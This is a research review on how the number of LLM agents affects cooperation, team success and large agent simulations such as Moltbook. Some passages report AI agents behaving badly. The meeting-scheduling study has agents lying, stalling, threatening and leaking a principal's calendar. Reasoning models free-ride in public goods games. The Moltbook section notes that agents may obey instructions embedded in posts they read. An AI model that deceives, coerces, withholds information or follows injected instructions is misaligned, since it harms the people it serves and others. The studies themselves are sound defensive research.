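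The paper's comparison of these types to the tribes in *Lord of the Flies* seems misleading, because the agents didn't know who else was playing and had no way to form an alliance. The types came from a statistical procedure set to find three clusters, and they partly reflect personalities the researchers wrote into the prompts. For example, 73% of agents with an optimistic personality were classed as Opportunistic, and 58% of the risk-averse ones as Conservative.

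If every agent made its request at random with probability C/N, where C is capacity and N is the number of agents, average demand would equal capacity. Mori and Johnson calculated that four such agents sharing two units would overload the system in 31% of rounds. LLM agents overloaded it in 54% of rounds with smaller models and 72.5% with larger ones.

The random players have a different aim, however. They match demand to capacity, while the prompt told the LLM agents to collect points. Suppose four players choose at random but each cares only about its own points. They reach a balance when requesting and staying away pay equally well, which happens at a probability p for which

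(1−p)³ + 3p(1−p)² = p³

The left side is the chance that at most one of the three other agents makes a request, and the right side is the chance that all three do. The two sides are equal when each agent makes a request about 65% of the time, and the system then overloads in 57% of rounds. So the smaller models did about as well as self-interested random players, and only the larger models did clearly worse.

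The experiment is often described by its total of 154 agents, but these were spread over 43 runs with three or four agents each. It therefore says nothing direct about larger groups. Mori and Johnson do give a formula for how total demand varies when agents make similar choices:

variance = Np(1−p) × [1 + (N−1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between two agents' choices. With p at one half and no correlation, demand typically strays from its average by 50% in a group of four and by 10% in a group of 100. With a correlation of only 0.1, the figures are 57% and 33%. Large groups of similar agents thus lose most of the steadiness that numbers would otherwise bring, although even these groups are steadier than small ones.

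### Capacity per agent

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of the number of agents from the effect of scarcity. Seven agents played a similar game with system capacities from one to six. When capacity was below about half a unit per agent, simple agents that made requests at random overloaded the system least. Above that, varied agents that learned from their results did better, with almost no overloads. This threshold stayed near half a unit per agent in groups of 7, 11 and 15.

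For seven electric cars, Johnson recommends simple, identical software if they share two charging stations, and varied models that learn if they share five. On this evidence, capacity per agent matters more than the number of agents. But the models were tiny and old, including GPT-2, and only predicted the next number in a series. Ordinary code turned their predictions into decisions and did the learning. The simple agents also had an advantage, because their request rate was set to exactly C/N, the capacity per agent. Applying the one-half threshold to current models would be risky.

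Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, tested five current models on a related problem. Sixteen agents each had a job to run on one of two servers before a deadline. Server A had broken down and recovered, but the status report still listed it as unavailable. In the decisive test, nine jobs remained, with time for one more attempt. Server A could complete six jobs and server B two.

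All nine agents received proof that A was working again. On four of the five models, nearly every agent then chose A, so they completed about six jobs and left B idle. Agents on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose B too often and completed 4.9 jobs. If each of the nine agents had chosen A at random with a probability of 74%, they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

Telling agents on two of the models that nine jobs remained didn't solve the problem. Giving each agent a different random number, with no explanation, raised GPT-6.1 Sol's result from 6.0 to 7.25 jobs and Gemini's from 5.0 to 7.25. When all nine agents got the same number, Sol's result fell to 5.1. The agents needed to differ in some way to avoid making the same choice.

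In tests with two models, Ezaki and colleagues also reduced the number of waiting jobs from nine to six. The loss disappeared because server A could handle all six. More agents did cause a failure here, but only once they outnumbered the places on A, the server they all preferred. By Ezaki and colleagues' formula, the avoidable loss is one job with seven agents and two with eight or more, since server B has only two places that can go unused.

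### Do more capable models cooperate less?

Mori and Johnson's larger models caused more overloads than the smaller ones, but personalities and other settings also varied between runs. The figures are also hard to reconcile. In one set of four-agent runs with large models, overload in 72.5% of rounds would require the average agent to take part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet 19 of the 20 agents in those runs were the Aggressive type, which took part in an overload in 21% of rounds on average.

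Other researchers have reached similar conclusions with different games. Rehm cites several reports that more capable or reasoning models cooperate less, including one by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games.

In GovSim, by contrast, larger models generally preserved the resource longer, as did models that were better at working out the sustainable catch. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) largely reproduced GovSim's results and found that models with reasoning-oriented training outperformed general-purpose models of similar size.

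Rehm's own results are more mixed. In the version where agents could pass laws, extended reasoning raised the share of runs in which the smallest lake lasted and nobody starved from 2.5% to 27.5%. In all eleven successful runs, the agents achieved this by removing members from the group. But with Qwen 3.5 Flash, the lake survived in three of five runs without reasoning and in none with it.

Differences between the games probably explain much of the disagreement. In a fishery, even a selfish agent does better in the long run if the fish stock survives, so an agent that thinks ahead has reason to limit its catch. In a public goods game, a selfish agent that reasons well will notice that it gets back less than it contributes. Better reasoning can therefore lead an agent to conserve or to free-ride, depending on the rules and on what its principal has asked for.

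The instructions strongly affected how often Willis and colleagues' strategies cooperated. In the public goods game, GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies cooperated 67% of the time under the Collective instructions and 9% under the Selfish ones. The three models differed much less from one another under the same instructions: their cooperation rates ranged from 39% to 68% under Collective and from 8% to 14% under Selfish.

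## Does adding agents make a team fail at its task more often?

Team members share a goal, so they have little reason to free-ride or take more than their share. Teams still fail often, but larger teams don't always fail more often. In some experiments success falls as agents are added, while in others it rises and then levels off. The result depends mostly on the task and on how the agents exchange information.

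### Fourteen kinds of failure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) compiled a catalogue of team failures called MAST, which several later studies have used. It draws on 1,642 traces (full records of runs) from seven systems that write programs, solve maths problems or carry out general tasks. The systems failed at 41% to 86.7% of their tasks.

Six experts read about 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. They began without a list of failures and read until new traces showed no new kinds of failure. Three annotators then labelled the same 15 traces, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection. When checked against the experts' labels, it found 77% of the failures they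 had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported were correct.

The result is a list of 14 failure modes in three categories. The percentages add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of all recorded failures, not of runs.

| Category | Failure modes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating a step (15.7%), not noticing that the task is finished (12.4%), ignoring the task's requirements (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), stepping out of role (1.5%) | 44% |
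| Misalignment between agents | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), guessing instead of asking (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) | 32% |
| Verification | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking partly or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) | 24% |

In one case of withheld information, an agent operating a phone knew the required username format but didn't tell its supervisor. The supervisor didn't ask, and the login kept failing. In a case of partial checking, ChatDev, a team of agents that play the staff of a software company, wrote a chess program. Its reviewers confirmed that the code compiled but never tested it against the rules of chess, and the program was unusable.

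Cemri and colleagues argue that many failures come from a team's design, not only from its model. To support this, they made two changes to ChatDev without changing its model. Clarifying the agents' roles, so that the one playing the chief executive had the last word, raised the success rate by 9.4%. Checking the program against the task's goal raised it by 15.6%.

The catalogue is weaker evidence about teamwork than its title suggests. Some of the failures it lists, such as repeating a step, drifting off the task or acting against one's own reasoning, can also happen to an agent working alone. Only three of the modes clearly need a second agent (stepping out of role, ignoring another agent and withholding information), and together they make up about 4% of failures. Teamwork may make the other modes more common, but the catalogue can't show this because it has no matching single-agent runs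 and doesn't vary the number of agents within a system.

It also doesn't show which of these modes cause a run to fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same labels to both failed and successful runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones, so the most common mode in the catalogue may often be harmless. Wrong checks appeared in 66% of failed runs but only 14% of successful ones.

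Labels assigned by a model should also be treated with some caution. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that failed runs often finish without any error message, and that different models can disagree about why the same answer failed. The broad categories are probably sound, though. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a random sample of 50 out of 3,211 failed runs was enough to find every broad category, but finding some rare failures, such as sycophancy, took thousands of runs.

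### Booking a meeting

*Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) varies the number of agents. Each agent works for a different person, so it sees only that person's calendar. In one scenario, several students each want a 30-minute meeting with a professor. In the other, the professor wants one 30-minute meeting with all the teaching assistants, who have few free times in common.

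Chugh and colleagues ran these scenarios with one, three, five and seven participants besides the professor. Either all agents used GPT-5.4, or one of them, usually the professor's, used Claude Opus 4.8. A run succeeded only if everyone agreed on the times and kept all earlier commitments. These are the success rates for the group meeting, each based on ten runs:

| How the agents talked | Models | 1 assistant | 3 assistants | 5 assistants |
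|---|---|---|---|---|
| In pairs, separate context for each conversation | GPT-5.4 only | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| In pairs, separate context for each conversation | Mixed | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| In pairs, one context for all conversations | GPT-5.4 only | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| In pairs, one context for all conversations | Mixed | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Group messages | GPT-5.4 only | not tested | 90% | 60% |
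| Group messages | Mixed | not tested | 90% | 80% |

With seven assistants and separate contexts, the GPT-5.4 groups succeeded in 20% of runs and the mixed groups again in none.

The mixed groups failed because the professor's agent had a separate context for each assistant, so when it wrote to one, it couldn't see what the others had said. Claude usually began by asking everyone when they were free, but it couldn't compare their replies. Some runs ended with assistants having different times for what was supposed to be one meeting. In others, the agents kept renegotiating and never settled on a time.

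GPT-5.4 more often proposed a time first. If the time suited everyone, each assistant could confirm it without knowing about the others. If one assistant couldn't come, the agents often failed to find another time.

A fall from seven successes in ten to none is very unlikely to be chance. It isn't a gradual effect of size, because with one assistant there is nothing to combine. When each agent kept all its conversations in one context, the mixed groups' success rate with seven assistants rose from 0% to 90%. The smaller differences in the table are much less certain. For example, the GPT-5.4 groups' fall from five successes with one assistant to two with seven could easily be chance.

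Each extra assistant also brings another timetable, so some of the decline may come from a harder task rather than from having more agents. Chugh and colleagues point out that one agent with all the calendars could solve each scenario, so none of them was impossible. An experiment could separate the effects of task difficulty and group size by having a single agent represent all seven assistants, which would keep the timetables but reduce the group to two agents.

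For the students' individual meetings, success with separate contexts and GPT-5.4 fell from 100% with one or three students to 60% with five. The professor's agent gave out slots in the order the requests arrived and turned later students away, even though moving an earlier booking would often have made room. A shared context didn't fix this, and it created new mistakes. Some students' agents mistook an existing meeting with an adviser for the one they were arranging. Claude also sent students updates about meetings that didn't involve them, which is a privacy problem.

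### Thanking each other and talking at once

Even one student agent and one professor agent, both running GPT-5.4, exchanged an average of 162 messages when arranging a single meeting. After booking it, they kept replying to each other's thanks and confirmations with more of the same. Pairs of agents in CAMEL did much the same in 2023. With seven students the total rose only to 205 messages, so these loops don't require a large group.

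They also cast doubt on part of *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which compares MAST with failures among agents that serve different principals. The paper concludes that repeated steps don't arise when each agent holds its own context. These agents had separate contexts, but their acknowledgment loops wasted effort in the same way as repeated steps, although such a loop isn't exactly a repeated step in a plan.

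Chugh and colleagues next let the agents write to the whole group, using software that delivered all messages to everyone in the same order. The GPT-5.4 groups then needed 20 to 25 times fewer messages than when they communicated in pairs with a shared context. The mixed groups needed 3 to 10 times fewer, but tended to succeed somewhat less often than before.

The agents were now talking over one another, because messages that arrive while a model is writing a reply don't affect that reply. Suppose Alice proposes Tuesday, Bob accepts, and Cara asks for Wednesday. Bob switches to Wednesday to suit Cara, while Cara switches to Tuesday to suit the others. Alice has seen Bob's switch but not Cara's, so she announces Wednesday. Each agent is being reasonable, but the group can go on like this indefinitely. Adding agents makes this worse because, by default, every agent tries to answer every message.

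### One agent that stalls or lies

In another test, one assistant's agent replied promptly but always gave an excuse for why the assistant couldn't come. With three assistants and group messages, bookings fell from 90% of runs to 0% for GPT-5.4 and 30% for the mixed groups. With five assistants, they fell to 10% and 50%. GPT-5.4 often booked the meeting and then cancelled it when that assistant's agent objected. Claude often booked nothing and waited for the professor to decide. Nobody had told the agents how many people the meeting needed or who could postpone it.

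Since one staller can block a meeting, larger groups are at greater risk simply because they are more likely to include one.

Lying also worked. In one attack, a faulty agent falsely told another that its principal's other appointment was cancelled. The lie succeeded in every run with two GPT-5.4 agents, and in 20% or 30% of runs with mixed pairs, depending on which model lied. This comparison favours the mixed pairs, because Chugh and colleagues had refined the attack on GPT-5.4. Threats worked less often. A student's agent that threatened to report the professor for discrimination got its way in 30% of GPT-5.4 runs and 10% of mixed runs.

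The agents also gave away information that looks harmless in small pieces. Several students' agents each asked when the professor was free on one weekday, then pooled the answers to reconstruct the whole week. In every run, the professor's agent disclosed when the professor was free and named the events on the calendar.

Chugh and colleagues propose a "social harness", software that would manage an agent's dealings with other agents as an ordinary harness manages its tools and memory. It has five layers:

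1. **Identity.** Agents sign their messages, so a recipient knows which agent sent a message and whom that agent works for.
2. **Communication.** The software delivers messages reliably and in order. It can collect everyone's answers before anyone responds, or have the group agree on the next speaker before a model starts to write.
3. **Personal firewall.** Each agent checks whether an incoming message makes sense and whether its sender has the authority to make the claim.
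4. **Shared norms.** The group fixes who may speak and about what, when a conversation ends, how many members are enough and who may postpone.
5. **Institutions.** Signed records allow someone to investigate afterwards and, for example, withdraw an agent's access.

The fourth layer would probably help honest agents most, since a rule for ending conversations would stop the acknowledgment loops and a minimum attendance would stop the staller. But Chugh and colleagues haven't tested the harness, and they acknowledge that it would slow agents down by making them wait their turn and check every message. Letting an agent see all its own conversations is a much simpler change, and the jump from 0% to 90% suggests that it should come first.

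### Teams that improve as they grow

Qian, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration* that adding agents can help. They arranged GPT-3.5 agents in a network with no loops. Each node had a worker agent that did the task, and each link had a critic agent that told the next worker what to improve. A network of 64 nodes with every pair linked had 64 workers and 2,016 critics.

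Agents pass only the finished piece of work along a link, without the conversation that produced it, so the longest prompt grows in proportion to the number of nodes. If they passed on everything, it would grow with the square of that number.

Qian and colleagues increased the number of nodes from 1 to 64 and averaged the quality of the results over four benchmarks. Quality rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, roughly following an S-shaped curve:

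quality = γ / (1 + e^(−β(log n − α))) + δ

Here n is the number of nodes, α sets where the steep part lies, β sets how steep it is, and δ and γ + δ are the lowest and highest levels. Sixteen nodes seemed a sensible choice, and most networks stopped improving at about a hundred agents.

They attribute this to more critics noticing rarer problems. Suppose a critic has a 1% chance of raising a particular issue. A fully linked network of four nodes has six critics and a 6% chance that at least one raises it, while a network of sixteen nodes has 120 critics and a 70% chance. The same arithmetic makes a failure somewhere in a large group more likely, but here it helps the team. The workers followed 93% of the critics' suggestions, so adding critics helps only if their advice is good.

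The results don't show that large teams are better in general. GPT-3.5 makes many mistakes for critics to correct. Going from one node to sixteen also made the output 7.5 times as long, and some of the scores tend to be higher for longer output. On a test of writing single functions, a lone agent solved 61% of the problems, while the six kinds of four-node network solved between 37% and 55%.

A simpler way to use more agents is to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. Qian and colleagues found that this raised performance by only 0.9% and stopped helping at about eight agents, probably because copies of one model make many of the same mistakes. Still, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) cites a comparison in which a vote among five answers usually beat automatically designed teams that cost up to ten times as much.

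### The same budget, divided differently

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an **independent** team, three agents work without communicating and a program joins their results. In a **centralised** team, an orchestrator assigns work to three agents and checks what they return. In a **decentralised** team, three agents debate for three rounds. A **hybrid** team has an orchestrator, and its members can also talk to one another.

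The table shows the single agent's success rate and each team's relative change from it, averaged over the models. For example, +81% in financial analysis means a rise from 35% to 63%.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Research on the web | 32% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 63% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
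| Fixing bugs in real software | 52% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Making items in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

On a sixth benchmark, which consists of command-line tasks, independent teams did 2% better than a single agent and centralised teams did 19% worse. The figures for this benchmark and for bug fixing are rough because each combination of model and team attempted only 20 tasks.

The program that joined the independent teams' answers neither compared them nor took a vote, so these teams' poor results are not evidence against voting. Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised ones 4.4 times, but these figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the traces. The teams' failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

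The budgets were also less equal than they appear. All systems had an average of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, but Yang and Shi point out that the paper describes no limit for individual tasks. A single agent took about seven turns, and a centralised team took about 28.

### A 45% rule that didn't transfer

Kim and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using a team if a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time. A strong agent leaves few failures for a team to correct, but the team needs just as much coordination. On the two software benchmarks, the rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat a single agent for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But the statistical effect behind the 45% figure disappears in a stricter analysis that accounts for correlation between results on the same benchmark.

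Some newer models still did better in teams. On web research, GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from 34% to 48%. Each score comes from 100 tasks, so GPT-5.2's gain could be chance. The Gemini gains are more convincing, though picking the best of four teams overstates them slightly.

In October 2026, Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer service tasks. The agents had to help simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a phone company while following the company's written policy. Yang and Shi compared a single agent with a team of three: an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database, and an agent that advised on policy.

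In Yang and Shi's 13 main combinations of model and company, the team did worse than a single agent in 12 and about equally well in one. On average, it lost 28 percentage points. In the two cases clearly below 45%, where the rule predicts a gain, it lost 13 and 22 points. The team could write several times as many tokens as a typical single agent, but it often reached its limit. When Yang and Shi removed the limit in three cases, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

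A flaw in the team explains part of this. Only the database agent could see the tool descriptions, so the orchestrator gave orders without knowing which tools existed. Of its orders to change the database, about 13% named a tool that didn't exist, and the database agent carried out only 25% exactly as written. A fix raised that 25% to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with it. Their results are strong evidence against this team but weaker evidence against teams that share tool descriptions. The models were also small or mid-sized.

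### When more agents help

Dividing a task among agents helps only if it saves time or effort. In financial analysis, one agent can read company filings while another reads the news and a third looks at the effect on operations, because none of them needs the others' results to begin. Making an item in Minecraft, however, takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team split the recipe lookup, an inventory check and the crafting among three agents, though any agent could look up the recipe instantly and all of them could already see the inventory.

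A team also needs a way to catch mistakes before they spread. Suppose a piece of work passes through ten agents and each has a 5% chance of spoiling it. The work comes through intact about 60% of the time. If a check after each step catches and repairs four in five mistakes, that rises to about 90%. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents in which the later ones committed to a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

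Adding a reviewer isn't enough if the reviewer can't tell correct work from incorrect work. In another case from the same paper, criticism from other agents made the group drop a minority view that was correct. ChatDev's reviewers missed the faulty chess program because they only checked that it compiled. Tests that run the program, such as those AgentVerse's GPT-4 teams wrote, are a better check.

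Communication can cancel out the benefit of adding agents. Suppose a team has 4,800 tokens for a task, and every pair of agents uses 100 of them to keep each other informed. Three agents use 300 tokens this way, but ten agents form 45 pairs and use 4,500, leaving only 300 for the task. If the ten report only to an orchestrator, they use 1,000. Kim and colleagues' hybrid teams, which had the most complicated arrangement, took 44 turns on average and did no better than centralised ones.

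Kim and colleagues also estimated how turns grow with the number of agents. Their formula predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, which would leave roughly 30 tokens per turn on the same budget. The prediction is shaky because the formula rests on averages from different kinds of team with at most four agents. Among teams of three, decentralised teams took more than twice as many turns as independent ones, so a team's arrangement matters at least as much as its size.

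Their most direct test of size used teams of up to nine agents on two older models. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised teams peaked with fewer agents, and centralised teams gained little beyond five. Qian and colleagues' networks kept improving well past these sizes, probably in part because their agents passed on only finished work and had no fixed budget to share.

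The number of agents by itself had no clear effect on success across all 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark that Kim and colleagues tested. Those teams were small, so this doesn't rule out an effect in larger ones.

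## What has been seen in populations of a thousand agents or more?

Most of the teams described so far had fewer than a dozen agents. Researchers have also run simulations with 500, 10,000 and a million agents, and Moltbook had more than a million accounts within a week of opening. These numbers can be misleading, because most of the agents do very little and each deals with only a few others.

### Up to a thousand agents in Minecraft

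In *Project Sid*, Ahn, Becker and colleagues at the company Altera (2024) put agents into Minecraft and let them talk, gather materials and move around freely. They first had to stop the agents from contradicting themselves. If one model call writes an agent's speech and another picks its actions, the agent can promise a neighbour a pickaxe but go exploring instead, and the neighbour then tries to mine with a pickaxe it doesn't have.

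Each agent therefore has ten modules that run at the same time, including memory, speech and goals. The controller module reads a summary, makes the main decision and sends it to the other modules, so that the agent's words match its actions. Another module compares what the agent expected with what happened. This helps prevent loops and errors that reinforce themselves. For example, an agent might say it is eating a bagel, later read its own words and stop looking for food.

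The best-known results come from small groups. In one experiment, 30 agents with the same personality had 20 minutes to build an efficient village. They took on roles such as farmer, miner and guard, and mostly kept them. When Ahn and colleagues removed the module that tracks other agents, the roles became more alike and kept changing.

Another experiment had 25 taxpayers, three campaigners and an agent that managed elections. The law set a tax of 20% of each agent's belongings, and the agents paid about that much without any police. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the agents voted to lower the rate to 5–10% and then paid 9%. When the researchers blocked changes to the law, payments stayed the same, so the campaigners had influenced votes rather than payments. The agents received a signal to deposit items at each tax season, which weakens the evidence that they paid out of respect for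 the law.

Only the study of culture used 500 agents, in a single run of two and a half hours. Twenty of them were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion about a Flying Spaghetti Monster, and the number of converts rose throughout. But Ahn and colleagues counted any agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a convert, even if it was rejecting the religion. Their method also didn't allow for leaving the religion, so the total could never fall. The run shows that mentions of the religion spread, much as news of the party did in Smallville.

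In runs with more than 1,000 agents, some agents stopped responding at times because the Minecraft server couldn't keep up. Ahn and colleagues analysed no results from those runs. They also report that their agents couldn't see and were bad at building things together. Some of these skill limits are out of date, since *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports that a team of agents has now won the game.

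### A million simulated social media users

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated the social networks X and Reddit with agents that all ran on Llama 3 8B, a small model. At each step, a clock activates some of the agents and a recommendation program picks posts for them to read. Each active agent then chooses from up to 21 actions, such as liking a post, commenting on it or doing nothing.

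In a test of polarisation, 196 agents with many followers discussed whether a successful novelist should risk her time on a more ambitious book. Their prompts made them cautious at the start, and their advice became more cautious over 80 steps. The shift was stronger with a version of the model that had no safety training.

Yang and colleagues then repeated the discussion with 10,196 and 100,196 agents and asked the same 196 agents for advice. The advice became more varied, and GPT-4o-mini judged it more helpful. They don't report whether the advice also became more extreme, so the comparison doesn't show whether polarisation grows with the number of agents.

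In the largest simulation, a million ordinary agents and the same 196 popular ones received four true news stories and a false version of each. On all four topics, posts resembling the false version outnumbered those resembling the true one. The wording might explain this, because the false stories were more dramatic and were the only ones with hashtags. Yang and colleagues didn't repeat this test with fewer agents.

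Most of the million agents were also inactive at any given time. An ordinary agent had a 1% chance of acting in each of the 60 steps, so it acted 0.6 times on average. About 55% of ordinary agents never acted (0.99^60 ≈ 0.55), and only about 10,000 were active in any one step.

### Did herding grow with the crowd?

Herding means copying the reactions of others. Yang and colleagues gave some Reddit comments one like at the start and others one dislike, as an earlier experiment with people had done. Agents reacted to the early like much as people did. After an early dislike, people tended to push the score back up, while agents were more likely to add dislikes or withhold likes.

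The most direct test of size used posts with false claims, for example that the Battle of France took place in Seattle. With 100 agents, an early like or dislike did not visibly change how much agents disagreed with the claim in their comments. With 10,000 agents, they disagreed clearly more when the post had an early dislike. Yang and colleagues conclude that herding becomes stronger as the number of agents rises. Herding was useful in this case because the agents were rejecting a false claim.

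But the number of posts rose together with the number of agents:

| | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in total | 219 | 21,919 |
| Agents active per step | about 10 | about 1,000 |
| Posts available to read at one time | 50 | 5,000 |
| Posts each active agent reads | 5 | 5 |
| Readers per available post and step | about 1 | about 1 |
| New comments per step | 14 | 1,393 |

The crowd around each post was therefore no larger in the big simulation. The amount of data did grow, from roughly 400 comments to 40,000. A difference too small to detect in 400 comments can be obvious in 40,000, so the herding may have been present at the smaller scale too.

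More data alone can't explain why average disagreement also rose, although the small simulation used only 1% of the posts, and those may have been unusual. A better test would keep the 219 posts and raise the number of agents from 100 to 10,000, so that each post actually attracts more agents.

### Ten thousand residents of a city

*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) simulated a city whose residents have jobs, money, moods and friends. The largest version had 10,000 agents running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent had about 492 interactions a day, of which about 466 were requests for information about the city, such as where something is, and only nine were messages to other agents.

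In the polarisation experiment, agents discussed gun control. When they talked freely, 39% became more extreme and 33% more moderate. When they received only messages they already agreed with, 52% became more extreme. When they received only opposing messages, 89% became more moderate and the other 11% switched sides.

Piao and colleagues see opposing messages as a possible remedy for polarisation. The result seems too good, since the 89% and 11% together cover every agent, so none held firm. People are rarely that easy to persuade, and agents have given in too easily since Smallville. The experiment does show that agents' views depend heavily on which messages reach them.

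Other experiments used 200 to 1,000 agents. In one with hundreds of agents, inflammatory messages spread further than neutral ones, and suspending the accounts that kept sending them worked better than cutting the links that carried the messages. Piao and colleagues compared 1,000 agents with 10,000 only for speed. One round took 43 seconds with 1,000 agents and almost eight minutes with 10,000, mostly because of the time spent waiting for the model.

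### Moltbook

Moltbook, a copy of Reddit for AI agents, opened on 27 January 2026. It is divided into topic communities called submolts, and people are only supposed to watch. According to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) gives a later total of over two million.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from the first eight months. They were written by 184,909 agents, only about 12% of the 1.5 million registered accounts. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million accounts, an average of 88 each. It also found that anyone could register accounts in bulk and that nothing verified that an account belonged to an AI.

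It is therefore hard to know how much of Moltbook is the work of agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) uses the timing of posts as evidence. An agent running on its own becomes active on a schedule, for example every four hours, while a person can tell it to post at any moment. The method takes the gaps between an account's posts and divides their standard deviation by their average. Gaps of 4, 4 and 4 hours give 0, and gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours give about 1.1. A value below 0.5 suggests an agent running on its own.

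This can show what triggered a post but not whose idea it was. An agent that posts every four hours may be following its owner's instructions to advertise a product. So the problem that Lee and colleagues raised remains, because public posts still don't reveal how much the owners dictate.

**Security** failed within days. On 31 January researchers disclosed that the site's database was open to anyone. It exposed 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens for agents, according to a notice that LampLighter (2026) shared in *A Social Media Network Exclusively for AI Agents*. Such a token typically lets its holder act as the agent. Posts are another risk, because their text enters the prompt of any agent that reads them, and the agent may follow instructions in it. Researchers have studied how agents on Moltbook share risky instructions. Spam was heavy enough that De Marzo and colleagues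 left flooded posts out of their growth figures.

Meta bought Moltbook in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026). By then much of the early excitement was fading. Weekly active agents peaked at about 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90%. In early October Moltbook still had about 10,000 new posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents joined each day.

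### Influence, or posts side by side?

Researchers disagree about how social Moltbook is. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents through the first month and found that the agents respond strongly to social rewards, adopt each community's norms and enforce them on others. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that much of the activity may imitate social media only superficially, without sustained exchanges between agents.

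The structure of the discussions gives each side some support. In discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies was typically only three comments long and rarely more than seven. Discussions grew wider rather than deeper because agents mostly replied to the original post. But agents do answer one another, since 87% of these discussions had at least one reply to another comment.

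Similar posts within a community are weak evidence of influence, because agents with similar instructions may choose the same community, and agents on the same model may write alike wherever they are. It is better evidence when an agent changes its posts after receiving votes, since it has reacted to something outside itself. But the votes may not be independent, because a person with 88 accounts could have most of them vote for one of the others.

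### A large population, a small circle

The number of agents in a population differs from the number that any one agent deals with, which one might call its circle. In the large systems, circles are small:

| System | Population | What one agent deals with |
|---|---|---|
| Project Sid | 500 | Agents close enough to hear; each town started with about 33 |
| OASIS, herding test | 10,000 | Five posts each time it is active |
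| AgentSociety | 10,000 | About nine messages sent a day |
| Moltbook | 184,909 active over eight months | About five comments on an average post |

A few very large discussions inflate the Moltbook average. About 0.5% of posts received 62% of all comments, and the other posts had about two comments each.

Each agent interacts with only a few others because reading uses many tokens. If each of 10,000 agents writes one 100-token post a day, reading them all takes an agent a million tokens, while reading five takes 500. In AgentSociety, nine messages per agent per day could link at most 0.2% of the 50 million possible pairs.

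Failures that start in conversation should therefore depend more on how many others each agent talks to than on the size of the population. In a Project Sid run of 500 agents, those in towns discussed more shared topics per head than those in the countryside, who met fewer others. This is only a hint, since it comes from one run, but both groups were part of the same population, so its size can't explain the difference.

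Small circles don't always stop a failure from spreading, though, because they can overlap. In the herding test with 10,000 agents, each active agent read five posts drawn at random from 5,000. If all of them had read the same five, each of those posts would have had about 1,000 readers per step instead of one, without any agent reading more. Moltbook may be closer to the case where agents read the same posts. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, so a false claim in a popular post could reach a large share of the agents.

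### What size costs in realism

Larger simulations usually have less capable or less active agents. The agents in OASIS ran on a small model, and *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) describes them as short-sighted, with little long-term reflection or learning from feedback. Agents in Emergence World formed grudges, which an agent that acts once or not at all has no time to do. If such a population stays peaceful, that is weak evidence of what better agents would do over several weeks.

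To save even more computation, AgentTorch called the model for types of people, such as an age group, rather than for each of the 8.4 million people it simulated. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reports an even larger population. When a population is made up of types, members of the same type rely on the same model responses, so the number of different decision-makers matters more than the total number of agents.

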